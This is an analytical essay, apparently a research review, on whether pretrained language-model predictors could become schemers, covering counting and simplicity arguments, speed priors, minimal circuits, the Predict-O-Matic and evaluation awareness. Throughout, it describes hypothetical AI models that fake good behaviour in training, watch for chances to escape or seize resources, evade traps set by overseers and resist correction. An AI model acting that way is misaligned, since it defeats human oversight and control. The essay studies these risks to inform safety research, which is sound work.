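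Networks can also learn the bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out data. The resulting networks classified the training data almost perfectly but got less than 53% of the test data right, compared with 50% for guessing. Ordinary training reached 98.5% even though it passed close to many of the bad solutions, because its bias towards solutions that generalise was strong enough to outweigh the number of bad ones.

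Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to all possibilities when there is no reason to favour any. Its answers depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. Choosing two random points on the circle gives 1/3. Choosing a random point along a radius as the chord's midpoint gives 1/2, and choosing the midpoint at random from the whole disc gives 1/4. "Random goal" is at least as vague a term as "random chord", so the probability that a random goal has some property also depends on how the goal is chosen.

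### Counting programs instead

The best reply to the addition example is that it counts functions when it should count programs. Steven Byrnes, commenting on Belrose and Pope's essay, argues that counting and simplicity amount to the same thing if one counts programs. He credits part of this reply to Hubinger. A short program leaves many bits free to take any value without changing what the program does.

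In a program 20,000 bits long, adding two numbers might take 1,000 bits. That leaves 19,000 bits free, so about 2¹⁹⁰⁰⁰ programs of this length add. Storing 992 answers takes about 14,000 bits. The remaining 6,000 can produce any behaviour on the other problems, so about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ programs memorise. The programs that add outnumber those that memorise by a factor of 2¹³⁰⁰⁰, so this way of counting predicts that networks will generalise.

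The same method shows how a large number of goals could still matter. Suppose a model has a 50-bit slot for its goal. If only one setting gives honest prediction, specifying that goal takes 50 bits. If every setting would lead to scheming, the schemer needs no bits to specify its goal, but it may need s bits to care about the long term and to connect its goal with doing well in training. The odds of a schemer against an honest model are then 2⁵⁰⁻ˢ to 1. If the code is efficient enough to specify accurate prediction in 10 bits, the odds become 2¹⁰⁻ˢ to 1, and with s = 15 the honest predictor is favoured by 32 to 1.

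So the reply supports counting as a method, but not its conclusion about predictors. Byrnes assumes an AI that is already capable enough to plan and deceive, which makes s small. He accepts that counting would be negligible evidence if there were other reasons to rule out scheming by a model that understands its situation. For a network that has only learned to predict text, much of the dispute is about how large s is.

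Another commenter on the essay asked why the number of goals still matters once each goal has a weight. It matters because the weights add up. Many long goals can together outweigh one short goal, so comparing only the shortest goal of each kind can mislead. But the argument now depends entirely on the weights, and "there are so many more of them" no longer means much without an estimate of them.

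*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* accepts counting arguments as some evidence but argues that they should carry less weight the further they are from how training works. A commenter replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any reasonable measure. The author answered with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Yet evolution made legs common among intelligent animals. Selection can make a feature common even when few of the possible outcomes have it, so one has to study the selection process.

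Belrose and Pope's second objection is that there may be no goals to count. They think networks learn many habits that depend on context, and that people describe the resulting behaviour in terms of goals. Even a system with an explicit criterion may not pursue it coherently. Their example is a system that generates many plans for a hospital operation and chooses the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With more plans to choose from, it would find ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the room for ever and never operating, rather than cunning ways to prevent lawsuits.

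The piecemeal planning that researchers have found in language models fits this view fairly well. But Belrose and Pope acknowledge that it doesn't settle which learned patterns will dominate in situations unlike the training data, and we need to know this when several patterns fit that data equally well. Their estimate that scheming has perhaps a 0.1% chance or less of arising spontaneously therefore needs more support than the failure of counting arguments provides.

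### How much a bit is worth

Even if we knew the lengths of two goals, we would still need to know how strongly training favours the shorter one. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways simplicity could matter. Training might favour simple solutions directly, in addition to favouring low loss, as the simplicity prior does. Or simplicity might matter only because it lowers the loss, since a shorter goal leaves more of the network free for other work.

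Carlsmith's estimates suggest that the second effect is tiny. If a trillion-parameter model devotes at most 1% of its parameters to concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 of them, each takes a million parameters or fewer. A schemer needs the same concepts to understand its training, so it saves parameters only on the pointer that turns a concept into a goal. Even with 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, a pointer to an average one needs no more than 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, he calculates, that is 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

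Under the simplicity prior, however, the same 50 bits amount to odds of about a quadrillion to one. This difference largely explains why some people find simplicity arguments compelling and others find them trivial. If training halves a solution's chances with every bit, 50 bits could decide the outcome, but if the bias works through spare capacity, almost anything else about training could outweigh 50 parameters.

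There is some reason to doubt that a simplicity bias this strong acts on goals. If it did, a schemer would have whichever long-term goal was shortest to encode, whatever its training was about. A network trained on novels and forum posts would aim to maximise hydrogen if that happened to be the shortest goal. Carlsmith is sceptical, and points out that in most accounts of scheming, the goals have some connection to training. Concepts that matter in training may also become easier to refer to, but that would shorten the honest goal at least as much, since few things are more relevant to a language model's training than the next token.

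A preference for simple beliefs is also easier to explain than a preference for simple goals. Patterns in the world are often simple, so a network that expects simple patterns will tend to predict better. But Carlsmith notes that, on most views, there is no true goal for a simple goal to resemble. A bias that helps networks learn facts might carry over to their goals, though it wouldn't improve their predictions there.

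### What networks find simple

A very small network shows how a bias towards simple functions can arise without anyone building it in. Take a single unit that reads two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. If w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Sixteen of them ignore the inputs, with 12 always giving 0 and 4 always giving 1. The other 11 settings each give a different function, and none of them outputs 1 only when exactly one input is 1. A setting picked at random therefore has a 59% chance of giving one of the two simplest of the 16 possible functions.

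Chris Mingard and colleagues studied the same effect in larger networks. According to Hubinger's talk, they compared ordinary gradient descent with drawing weights at random from the distribution that training starts from and keeping only the draws that performed well. The two methods found a given solution with fairly similar probabilities. This supports low path dependence, since random draws don't follow any path. It also suggests that much of the bias comes from how many settings of the weights produce each function.

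Carlsmith reports a further finding from this line of research, on networks that turn a string of bits into a single bit. Random weights were more likely to produce functions with low Lempel-Ziv complexity, a measure related to how well a compression program can shorten the list of outputs. Researchers connect this with a theoretical result called the Levin bound. If random weights give a function f with probability p, someone who knows the sampling procedure can encode f in about log₂(1/p) bits, because likelier functions can have shorter codes. The length of the shortest program for f, K(f), is then at most log₂(1/p) + c, where c covers the description of the procedure. Rearranging gives

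p ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c).

Carlsmith suspects that this bound shows very little, since a bound of the same form seems to hold for any distribution over the weights. It is also only an upper limit, so it prevents complicated functions from being common but doesn't guarantee that simple ones are. The constant c may also be much larger than the difference in complexity between two goals. The experiments are better evidence, because their results could have shown no bias toward simple functions.

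But these studies measure the simplicity of functions, and an objective is part of how a network computes a function. Two networks that give the same output for every input count as the same function, even if one searches for accurate predictions and the other uses heuristics. A schemer and an honest predictor would be different functions, because they behave differently on some inputs outside the training data. One could in principle compare the lengths of their full descriptions, but nearly all of each description would be knowledge of the world, and no existing measure could detect a difference of 20 bits in a trillion-parameter network.

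Belrose and Pope point out that networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply on a subtle sign that it can escape. This is only a weak reason to doubt that a language model would scheme, because language models have to react sharply to small changes anyway. For example, adding "not" to a sentence can reverse what should come next.

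Experiments in which two rules fit the training data equally well bear more directly on the question. In an example from Hubinger's talk, a network learns to sort two kinds of shape, one always blue and the other always red. When tested with the colours swapped, such networks always sort by colour. One commenter argued that a related preference in image classifiers, for texture over shape, comes mostly from the data. Developers often train on small random crops, which preserve texture but cut up shapes, and networks trained on larger crops do learn shape. Similarly, the amount of history in the input of the transformer that predicted planetary orbits determined which method it learned. Which rule is easiest to learn evidently depends on the data and the network's design, as well as the rule's length.

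Such ties can also be easy to break. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites a game in which an agent learned to run to the right because the coin it was supposed to collect was always at the right-hand edge. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to make the agent go for the coin. Varying the training levels doesn't help with a schemer, which would collect the coin wherever it was for as long as training lasted.

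Researchers could use experiments like these to measure how strongly training favors shorter goals. They would build pairs of tied goals with known description lengths and record how often training produces the shorter one. If all of 100 runs produced the shorter goal, they could be fairly confident that the odds in its favor were at least 30 to 1, a preference of about 5 bits. Confirming a preference of 20 bits would take millions of runs.

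## What a penalty on computation favours

Description length does not measure how long a program takes to run. But a transformer puts every token through the same fixed number of layers, so computation used to reason about one thing can leave less for another. An optimizer that aims at accurate predictions can start predicting the next token immediately. One that aims at paperclips also has to work out that it is in training, that bad predictions would get it changed, and that it should therefore predict well for now. If computation is scarce, the paperclip optimizer should predict slightly worse. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* describes the hope that a harsh enough penalty on computation would "squeeze out" this extra reasoning.

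According to Carlsmith, a schemer's extra work includes deciding to do well in training and repeatedly checking whether it can now escape or take control. If it also sabotages its developers in the meantime, it has to cover that up. He thinks the decision is probably easy, but the checking may be hard when people set traps. He compares the checking to choosing the moment for a coup in a police state that controls much of what the plotters see. A schemer can avoid most of this work by behaving exactly like an honest model until an obvious opportunity comes along, though it may wait too long.

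### Length plus the logarithm of time

The usual way to count both length and time is Levin complexity, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin. A program of l bits that takes t steps to produce its output has a cost of

l + log₂ t,

and the Levin complexity of an output is the lowest cost of any program that produces it. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program.

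Suppose a direct predictor is 1,020 bits long and takes a million steps, while a schemer is 1,000 bits long but takes a billion steps, because it works out from scratch what training rewards. (Real networks are vastly longer, but only the difference in length matters.) Adding the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps to the length gives 1,020 + 19.9 = 1,039.9 for the direct predictor and 1,000 + 29.9 = 1,029.9 for the schemer. The schemer's total is 10 bits lower because running a thousand times longer adds 10 bits, which is less than the 20 it saves in length. Its total would be higher only if it ran more than about a million times longer than the direct predictor.

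Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, published in 2002, is based on the idea that whatever machine generates our data probably has limited resources. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, says that the total probability of everything that no method can compute within time t should be at most inversely proportional to t. His earlier *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* builds such a prior by running all programs in phases. Phase i runs each program of length l ≤ i bits for up to 2ⁱ⁻ˡ steps. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. A program first finishes in the phase equal to its Levin cost, rounded up. Each l-bit program that finishes in phase i contributes 2⁻ⁱ × 2⁻ˡ to the prior.

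This counts length twice, once in the phase and once in the program's own weight. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) proves that the speed prior is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to weighting each program by 2⁻²ˡ/t. The paper also proposes a variant that uses 2⁻ˡ/t, which is 2 to the power of minus the Levin cost. In the example, the original speed prior favours the schemer by about a billion to one, and the variant favours it by about a thousand to one.

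Both priors do favour fast programs in a weaker sense. As the data grow, programs whose running time grows faster than that of the fastest program lose all their influence. But the penalty on a schemer that is always a thousand times slower than the fastest program stays at about 10 bits however much data there is, so this result doesn't remove it.

A penalty proportional to time can reverse the outcome. If every million steps adds one bit, the direct predictor's total is 1,021 bits and the schemer's is 2,000. The schemer has the lower total again if the penalty is less than about one bit per 50 million steps.

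| Penalty | Direct predictor | Schemer | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 1,020 | 1,000 | Schemer |
| Length plus log₂ of time | 1,039.9 | 1,029.9 | Schemer |
| Twice the length plus log₂ of time | 2,059.9 | 2,029.9 | Schemer |
| Length plus one bit per million steps | 1,021 | 2,000 | Direct predictor |
| Length plus one bit per billion steps | 1,020.001 | 1,001 | Schemer |
| Length only, with a limit of 10 million steps | 1,020 | Impossible | Direct predictor |

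The last row is closest to a transformer. Designers fix a transformer's depth before training, so gradient descent adjusts its weights without choosing between programs with different running times. The network can only do reasoning that fits in its layers, and that reasoning carries no penalty unless it displaces something useful. With a limit of 10 billion steps, both programs would fit and the schemer would be favoured by 20 bits.

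### Can the smallest circuit contain a schemer?

In *Open question* (2018), Paul Christiano posed a cleaner version of the question, asking whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem, such as predicting a person's behaviour to some level of accuracy, could be a "daemon", an agent that predicts well only because doing so happens to suit its own goals. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple logic gates, such as AND and OR, with no loops.

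He suspected that it couldn't. Suppose part of the circuit computes whether to predict well, and the answer is always yes. Replacing that part with a fixed "yes" would give a smaller circuit with the same predictions, so the original wasn't the smallest. The smaller circuit could also never decide to stop predicting well.

This works if the decision sits in a separate part of the circuit, but an agent's reasoning about its goals could be mixed with its reasoning about the problem. In the extreme case, cryptography could scramble the circuit so that no efficient procedure could find the part to remove. A smaller circuit might still exist, but a proof couldn't rely on an efficient method for building it. Christiano also thought the question mattered mostly as practice for harder ones, since nearly all realistic training has a strong bias towards simplicity. He was fairly convinced that daemons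 are a real problem in searches for short programs with no limit on computation.

Hubinger and colleagues went further in their 2019 paper and conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for a problem can be an inner optimizer at all. About three months later, Evan Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that a minimal circuit could produce deceptive behaviour after all. The argument runs as follows:

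1. Take a varied set of tasks, such as "classify this image, given these labelled examples". Assume that the smallest circuit with a high enough average score on the set works by learning. For each task, it searches for a policy (a rule for choosing outputs) and then runs it.
2. Assume that on at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy.
3. Combine the tasks into one large task, which starts by picking one of the originals at random and then follows that task's rules and rewards.
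4. The average score on the large task equals the average score on the set. The smallest circuit that scores well enough is therefore the same circuit as before.
5. That circuit runs a deceptive policy whenever the large task picks the bad case. So there is a single task whose minimal circuit behaves deceptively.

The last three steps are sound, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the two assumptions. A commenter pointed out that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so any other property could replace it. If minimal circuits for some set of tasks sometimes wrote in rhyme, the same proof would give a single task whose minimal circuit sometimes wrote in rhyme.

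Another commenter questioned the first assumption, asking why a minimal circuit would use gates to search for a policy when it could store a good one. Hubinger answered that storing a policy for every task eventually takes more gates than learning them. If each policy takes 1,000 gates and a general learning algorithm takes a million, the learner is smaller once there are more than 1,000 tasks. This seems right for very large sets of tasks, though a circuit might do better still with good heuristics that many tasks share.

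The second assumption is more doubtful for language models. Hubinger's reason for it is that a fast search favours policies that are easy to find, rather than fast ones. These will tend to be simple, so the simplicity bias that the penalty on size was meant to counter returns in the inner search's choice of policy. However, the search has to cover policies capable of deception. The best-understood inner learner, the least-squares method in small transformers, searches only over matrices, none of which can plan to deceive anyone. The argument shows that a penalty on circuit size can't guarantee safety, but it gives little reason to expect an actual predictor to contain a search over deceptive policies.

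### Storing the conclusion

A schemer might also reduce the penalty by working out once that it should predict well and storing the answer. After that, it would only need enough computation to look the answer up. Hubinger describes this as one of the main weaknesses of the argument from speed in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022).

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, written the same year, replies that storing information makes a program longer. Suppose 30 of the direct predictor's 1,020 bits encode the goal of prediction. The 1,000-bit schemer leaves those out and stores a 10-bit goal of its own. If it adds the 30 bits to save time, plus 15 bits for a test of whether training is over, it grows to 1,045 bits. It is then longer than the direct predictor and, because of the test, slightly slower, so it does worse under every penalty in the table.

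That leaves the schemer that works everything out afresh, and its success depends on how efficiently it searches. Finding a 30-bit goal by blind trial and error could take about a billion (2³⁰) attempts. If each attempt takes as long as a prediction, this adds 30 bits to the Levin cost, which cancels the 30 bits saved by leaving out the goal. The schemer in the example does better because its knowledge of the world narrows the search to about a thousand candidates, so it takes only a thousand times as long as the direct predictor. The 2022 post argues that storing a fact will usually add less to the Levin cost than rediscovering it, since any search has to try wrong answers first. That is plausible for most facts, but less clear for what training rewards, which a model that knows a lot about AI might work out very quickly.

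Storing a rule such as "do well in training" may also be unstable. Carlsmith points out that once the rule drives the behaviour, gradient descent might keep the rule and discard the goal that led to it, leaving a model that just does well in training.

### The shortcuts that time penalties reward

Penalising time is also less attractive as a safety measure because it has two opposing effects, which Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. It should discourage inner optimizers, because running ready-made heuristics is quicker than searching. But if an inner optimizer forms anyway, the penalty favours one that aims at a proxy that is quick to evaluate, even if that proxy predicts slightly worse.

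*Musings on the Speed Prior* gives an example from physics. A program has to predict the motion of balls bouncing in a box, and in training the balls collide only with their near neighbours. With 100 balls, checking every pair takes 4,950 checks. If each ball has six neighbours, checking only those takes 300. The short, general rule is to check every pair, but a penalty on time favours checking only neighbours. That shortcut fails once the balls start to mix. A strong enough penalty favours a table of memorised answers, at least if looking up an answer takes little time.

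A penalty on time could therefore make a predictor less likely to scheme but more likely to have learned a proxy for accuracy that is quick to compute. More varied training data would help with the second problem, because the proxy would lead to wrong predictions on training examples where the balls mix.

### What the layers can spare

Carlsmith roughly estimates how much computation scheming would use in a real network. Suppose a model has 1,000 layers and can do at most 10,000 sequential reasoning steps per input. If deciding to do well in training takes ten of those steps, and useful work can't start until the decision is made, the schemer loses about 0.1% of its computation. He estimates that having a simpler goal saves it at most 0.0001% of its parameters. On these figures, he thinks the loss outweighs the saving, but he warns that either could be too small to matter beside larger influences,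 such as when the developers stop training.

Suppose the part of the loss that more computation can reduce is 1 nat, and that it is proportional to computation to the power of −0.05. Losing 0.1% of its computation then raises the schemer's loss by about 0.00005 nats per token. This is tiny, but it applies to every token, whereas a typical proxy fails only in rare contexts. Over ten trillion tokens it adds up to 500 million nats, which would be decisive for an ideal Bayesian learner. It is much less certain that gradient descent would respond to such a small difference.

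A schemer's extra reasoning might also not worsen its predictions at all. Carlsmith's estimate assumes that the model has to finish deciding before it starts predicting, but a transformer can do many things in parallel within a layer. Many tokens are also easy to predict, and the solver in the MesaNet language models could usually stop early without losing accuracy. If ordinary transformers also have computation to spare on easy tokens, a schemer could do its extra reasoning there without predicting any worse.

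The network could then reuse the result through attention, but if it computes the result at layer 20 of one position, later positions can read it only from layer 21 onwards. Those positions don't need to repeat the computation, but their first 20 layers run without its result.

### When a model can write its reasoning down

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are much less constrained. Each token a model writes goes back in at the first layer, so the next pass can start from a conclusion reached late in the previous one. A 100-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens can run a chain of up to a million layers. Ten layers spent on deciding to cooperate would be 10% of a single pass but only 0.001% of that chain. Searching for the training goal instead of storing it also becomes more practical. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* concedes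 that if a model has memory that lasts across episodes, it can spread the computation for its planning over all of them, and the penalty on time may disappear.

In ordinary pretraining, the model predicts existing text and writes nothing itself, so any reasoning about training has to fit within its layers. The argument from speed is therefore strongest for a pure predictor and weaker for a model that learns by reinforcement to reason at length. Reinforcement pretraining falls in between, because the model writes a thought before it predicts.

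Recent experiments suggest that models can do a good deal of computation within their layers, without writing out their reasoning. In Dong and colleagues' 2025 work on reinforcement pretraining, learning to reason in writing improved the model's predictions of the hardest tokens by only a few percentage points over no written reasoning, so the model was already doing most of the useful work without it. Unwritten planning seems more limited. The models in Hanna and Ameisen's 2026 tests planned little of a rhyming line in advance, and the Sokoban agent planned better when it had extra time, so at least one hidden search was limited by time.

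None of these experiments tested reasoning about training, which may need less planning than a rhyme. A model doesn't have to invent the idea of scheming if it has read about it. Carlsmith found in 2023 that GPT-4 could explain deceptive alignment when asked. Recalling a known strategy should take far fewer steps than deriving it, so in large current models, deciding to scheme probably takes too little computation for a penalty to rule scheming out. Detecting traps should take more, because each new situation needs a judgement that the model can't recall.

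Developers can partly control how much a schemer's extra reasoning counts against it. Carlsmith suggests putting models under time pressure, setting traps that take more thought to recognise, and making models plan in readable text rather than internally. Planning in text gives a schemer more time to think, but lets people read more of its thinking. Models that reason by repeatedly updating an internal state, like those *LoopRPT* trained in 2026, would get the extra time without leaving a readable record.

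## Arguments that a predictor would aim at world outcomes

Pretraining on old text doesn't reward a model for changing the world, but some people expect a capable enough predictor to try. *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a short story by the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, is a well-known version of this worry. It is about a forecasting machine whose makers want only accuracy.

### The strategist inside the Predict-O-Matic

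*Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* summarises the story's main ideas. People vote and trade on the machine's forecasts, so its answers shape events. A grim future that never changes might suit the machine because it would be easy to predict. One passage describes a cluster of connections inside the machine that thinks strategically. The learning algorithm keeps this cluster because the useful information it generates outweighs the errors it causes when it manipulates the output for its own purposes.

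Suppose the cluster's information lowers the average loss by 0.05 nats and its manipulation raises it by 0.001. Deleting the whole cluster would raise the loss by 0.049 nats, so training wouldn't favor deleting it. But gradient descent can also change part of the cluster, and supplying the same information without manipulating anything would lower the loss by another 0.001 nats. The manipulation would be protected only if it relied on the same weights as the information, so that training couldn't weaken it without losing some of the information. This account also doesn't explain where the cluster's other purposes came from.

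The story compares the problem to a prediction market, where a trader who can cause an unlikely event has a reason to bet on it first. If shares that pay a dollar cost one cent, the trader gets back a hundred times the stake. Something like this may have happened in 2017, when an apparently fake poll put a singer ahead of a sitting US senator. On the betting site PredictIt, shares in the senator's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before recovering to 70. Most of the real cases in the post involve people who already wanted something, such as money, or governments that imposed fixed surnames to count and tax their subjects. These cases show that interfering with the world can benefit a forecaster, but not that training for accuracy creates a wish to interfere.

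### What general ability is for

A more direct argument starts from the reason a predictor has general abilities at all. Imagine a model that predicts what a camera will show. The surest way to have no errors would be to seize the camera and cover the lens, since a black picture is trivial to predict. Training on old recordings never gives the model a chance to do this, so it may seem that the model could never learn to. The argument for expecting it anyway goes like this:

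1. A capable predictor makes thousands of small decisions every second, such as which inputs to attend to, which calculations to do first and when to stop.
2. Training has shaped these decisions to serve accuracy. The model has general abilities only because they improved its predictions.
3. A general enough model will eventually understand that people act on its predictions, and that it runs on hardware it might be able to hack.
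4. The natural generalisation is to use these new options for the same purpose as the old ones. So the model will act on the world to make its predictions more accurate.

The last step is a default expectation, not a logical necessity, and it assumes too readily that a model's search can compare any option the model has knowledge of. A model may contain thorough knowledge of hacking without "hack this computer" being among the options its search compares. For example, the least-squares search in small transformers would still compare only matrices, even if the network around it contained complete knowledge of computers. The argument is much stronger for a model with one general planner that uses all of the model's knowledge to generate options, but researchers have not yet found such a planner in a language model.

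Another reply is based on how gradient descent works. Before training could produce a model that steers people only outside training, it would have to produce one that sometimes fails to detect that it is still in training. On those occasions, the model would give a prediction meant to influence people instead of the most accurate one. If this happens on one token in a thousand and adds 2 nats of loss each time, the average loss rises by 0.002 nats. The training text is already fixed, so steering cannot change it to make up for the loss, and the gradient weakens whatever caused the steering.

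However, a dangerous predictor might never go through a stage of clumsy attempts to steer outcomes. A model that wants accuracy over the long run makes the same predictions as a harmless one while it is too limited to think of steering. By the time it understands that it could steer, it may also understand that steering during training would get it changed. If so, it would hold back, and its loss would never distinguish it from a harmless model.

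A model that aims at world outcomes could escape correction by steering only when it wouldn't be caught, but this assumes that it already has the broader aim and that it realises at about the same time that it can steer and that training would correct it for steering. A model that predicted well in training and crashed everywhere else would also escape correction, and nobody expects training to produce one. When training does penalise a model for clumsy steering, the update could make the model better at recognising training instead of making it steer less. But "never steer" is a far simpler rule to learn than "plan how to steer without getting caught", and it works at least as well on fixed text. A model that steers is therefore still possible, but the argument needs some positive reason to expect one.

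In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Cohen and Hutter consider an argument they trace to the AI researcher David Krueger, that "achieve this as well as possible" is a simpler idea than "achieve this as a person would". A model that learns by predicting people might therefore switch from the human way of doing things to the best way, which could involve seizing power. Cohen and Hutter answer that the training data are full of people doing things imperfectly, and that no one in the data has ever taken over the world to make sure of finishing a task. This answer is convincing for ordinary text, because a model that gave typical human choices a tenth of their correct probability would have 2.3 nats more loss on each of them.

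The other argument is from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk. He pointed out that anything that can simulate a person's reasoning about means and ends must itself be able to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter agree, but note that a planner also needs a goal, a list of available actions and an account of what those actions do. If a model simulates a manager who is planning to buy computers by email, the planner produces some emails, but no computers arrive unless something sends those emails. If developers connect the model to an email account, the emails may well get sent, but they would still serve the manager's goal.

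### Predicting well for some other reason

Hubinger and colleagues argued that an agent that wants something other than accuracy, such as paperclips, can score well mainly by predicting accurately as a means to getting what it wants. To follow this strategy, the agent has to know that it is in training and that bad predictions would change it. It also has to care about something beyond the current episode and expect to keep its goal until it has a chance to act on it.

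Knowledge of this kind is part of situational awareness. According to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), a model has situational awareness if it knows facts about itself, can make inferences about its situation and acts on that knowledge. The SAD benchmark tests for situational awareness with more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. Models can also use such knowledge without seeing examples. In one experiment, models passed a test after researchers fine-tuned them only on a description of it.

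Pretraining rewards situational awareness to some extent. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it could help a model predict how people selected the training data, what AI companies will do or what other AI systems will write. They expect these gains to be small, so a predictor might stay unaware of its situation for longer than other models. A commenter on their work thought the incentive would grow as developers cleaned their data more thoroughly. If developers remove duplicates, for example, a model with this information can assign a lower probability to a passage it has already seen. A predictor can write convincingly about people who understand its situation without applying that understanding to itself.

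*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence about models before fine-tuning. The study looked for signs that six open models, with 7 to 49 billion parameters, can tell when they are being tested. Simple linear probes on every model's activations could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, with a best AUROC above 0.7. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random test prompt higher than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5.) In the Olmo models, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training, the signal was already present after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, strengthened it, and later stages left it about the same.

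This finding is weaker than the name "evaluation awareness" suggests. Exam questions and everyday requests are different kinds of text, and a good predictor would distinguish them just as it distinguishes recipes from contracts. A deceptive agent must also believe that the test is about itself and that its answer will affect what it becomes. The study also found that steering, in which researchers alter the activations directly, had a larger effect after each training stage. So the pretrained models already held information about testing, but it influenced their behaviour less than it did later.

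*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) cites work showing that language models can recognise when researchers apply dropout to their activations. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network, and developers normally use it only during training, so a model could in principle infer from it that it was being trained. However, many large models train without dropout, and a model that notices a disturbance may still be far from knowing what it means.

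There is much less evidence about goals that extend beyond the episode. Hubinger and colleagues think that a pretrained model would by default use any machinery for long-term planning only to predict people who plan. In the coin-flip test described earlier, the pretrained model typically showed no clear preference between the two outcomes. This is weak evidence against the model having a preference about what happens next, though a single kind of test could easily miss one.

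Cohen and Hutter doubt that a deceptive agent could keep itself intact even if it arose. They argue that some part of the network must work out what a person would write, and that the agent's only useful job during training is to approve that part's answer. Training should therefore replace the agent with a fixed "yes", or use its weights for something more helpful, such as spotting exceptions. The agent can't prevent this through its choice of outputs, because anything other than approval makes the predictions worse.

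The reasoning resembles Paul Christiano's argument about the smallest circuit and shares its weakness, since there may be no separate part to replace. Cohen and Hutter reply that weights that serve two functions tend to lose the one that training no longer rewards. For example, a network that learned to recognise both pictures and music would gradually forget the music if training continued with only pictures. That seems right if the agent's planning is useless for prediction. If the same planning also helps the network predict people, training will keep most of it, and only the goal attached to it is likely to fade. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their argument isn't conclusive.

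### Whether the predictor recognises itself

An agent that wants to survive training has to recognize some object in the world as itself. John Maxwell (2019) argues in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that a predictor wouldn't do this by default. It might know about a machine called the Predict-O-Matic that makes accurate forecasts, and still think about that machine as it does any other object. Similarly, people have to study brains from the outside to understand them, even though they have brains themselves.

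Evan Hubinger replied in the comments that a bias towards simplicity would push the other way. Once a predictor has to model itself, its weights hold much the same information twice, in the machinery that makes its predictions and in its description of that machinery. Using the machinery for both purposes would take fewer bits. Maxwell answered that a predictor could share this information without recognising itself, just as someone can use a single mental picture for every stapler in the office without believing there is only one stapler.

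Both points seem correct, and how much they matter depends on the data. A network can't store a complete second copy of itself, so if it often had to predict its own exact output, it would almost have to reuse its own machinery. Predicting ordinary web text requires much less, since a rough idea of how chatbots write is enough to predict most pages that a chatbot wrote.

Another commenter described a case in which a predictor serves a goal without recognising itself. Suppose it believes that the metal box on someone's desk always gives whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips. The owner asks the box how likely some digital records are to survive for 100 years. Their survival depends on how well the owner protects them, which depends on the box's forecast. A low forecast would make the owner give up on the digital copies and buy paper and paperclips. So the predictor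 expects the box to give the lowest forecast that would come true, and gives that forecast itself. The predictor is the box, so its belief about the box turns out to be correct.

The example is consistent, but it doesn't explain why the predictor would believe this about the box. A belief that the box favours staples would confirm itself just as well. A record of ordinary, accurate forecasts gives no reason to prefer either belief to the belief that the box tries to be accurate. The danger would be greater if the box had already steered people a few times by accident, because the predictor could then learn the pattern and continue it.

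### The outside world as spare computing power

Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that a predictor might become dangerous just by managing its own thinking. As Cohen and Hutter restate the argument, good predictions sometimes require decisions about what to think about, and whatever makes those decisions needs the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to achieve with all of humanity's resources. The part of the predictor that decides what to think about would notice this and try to take control of those resources.

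Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which a model that manages its internal resources well could start using the rest of the world as a computing resource too. Avoiding this requires the model to maintain what they call a Cartesian boundary between itself and everything else. They think it would be very hard to tell from behaviour where a model's boundary lies, at least without deceiving the model about its situation. They therefore hope that the right boundary is the more natural one to learn, or that tools will let researchers look inside the network.

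A predictor might also cause trouble without crossing the boundary, by searching for a program that solves some problem and running one that has harmful goals. An AI that shared human values would try to avoid this because the result would be bad, but a pure predictor has no reason to avoid it.

Lack of time makes it hard for an ordinary language model to use the outside world to improve its predictions. It produces each prediction after a fixed number of layers, usually within a fraction of a second. If it tried to take over a data centre, the results would come too late to help with the current token. They would help only a model whose objective included later predictions, or one that could wait for the results, as a model with tools and a long time to reason can.

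Cohen and Hutter's main reply is about what an agent inside the network would believe. To choose actions, an agent needs some model of what its actions do. Cohen and Hutter compare two such models:

- In the small one, the agent's choices affect the calculation that is producing the current prediction, and nothing after that.
- In the large one, the agent's choices also affect a computer on Earth, and through it the rest of the world.

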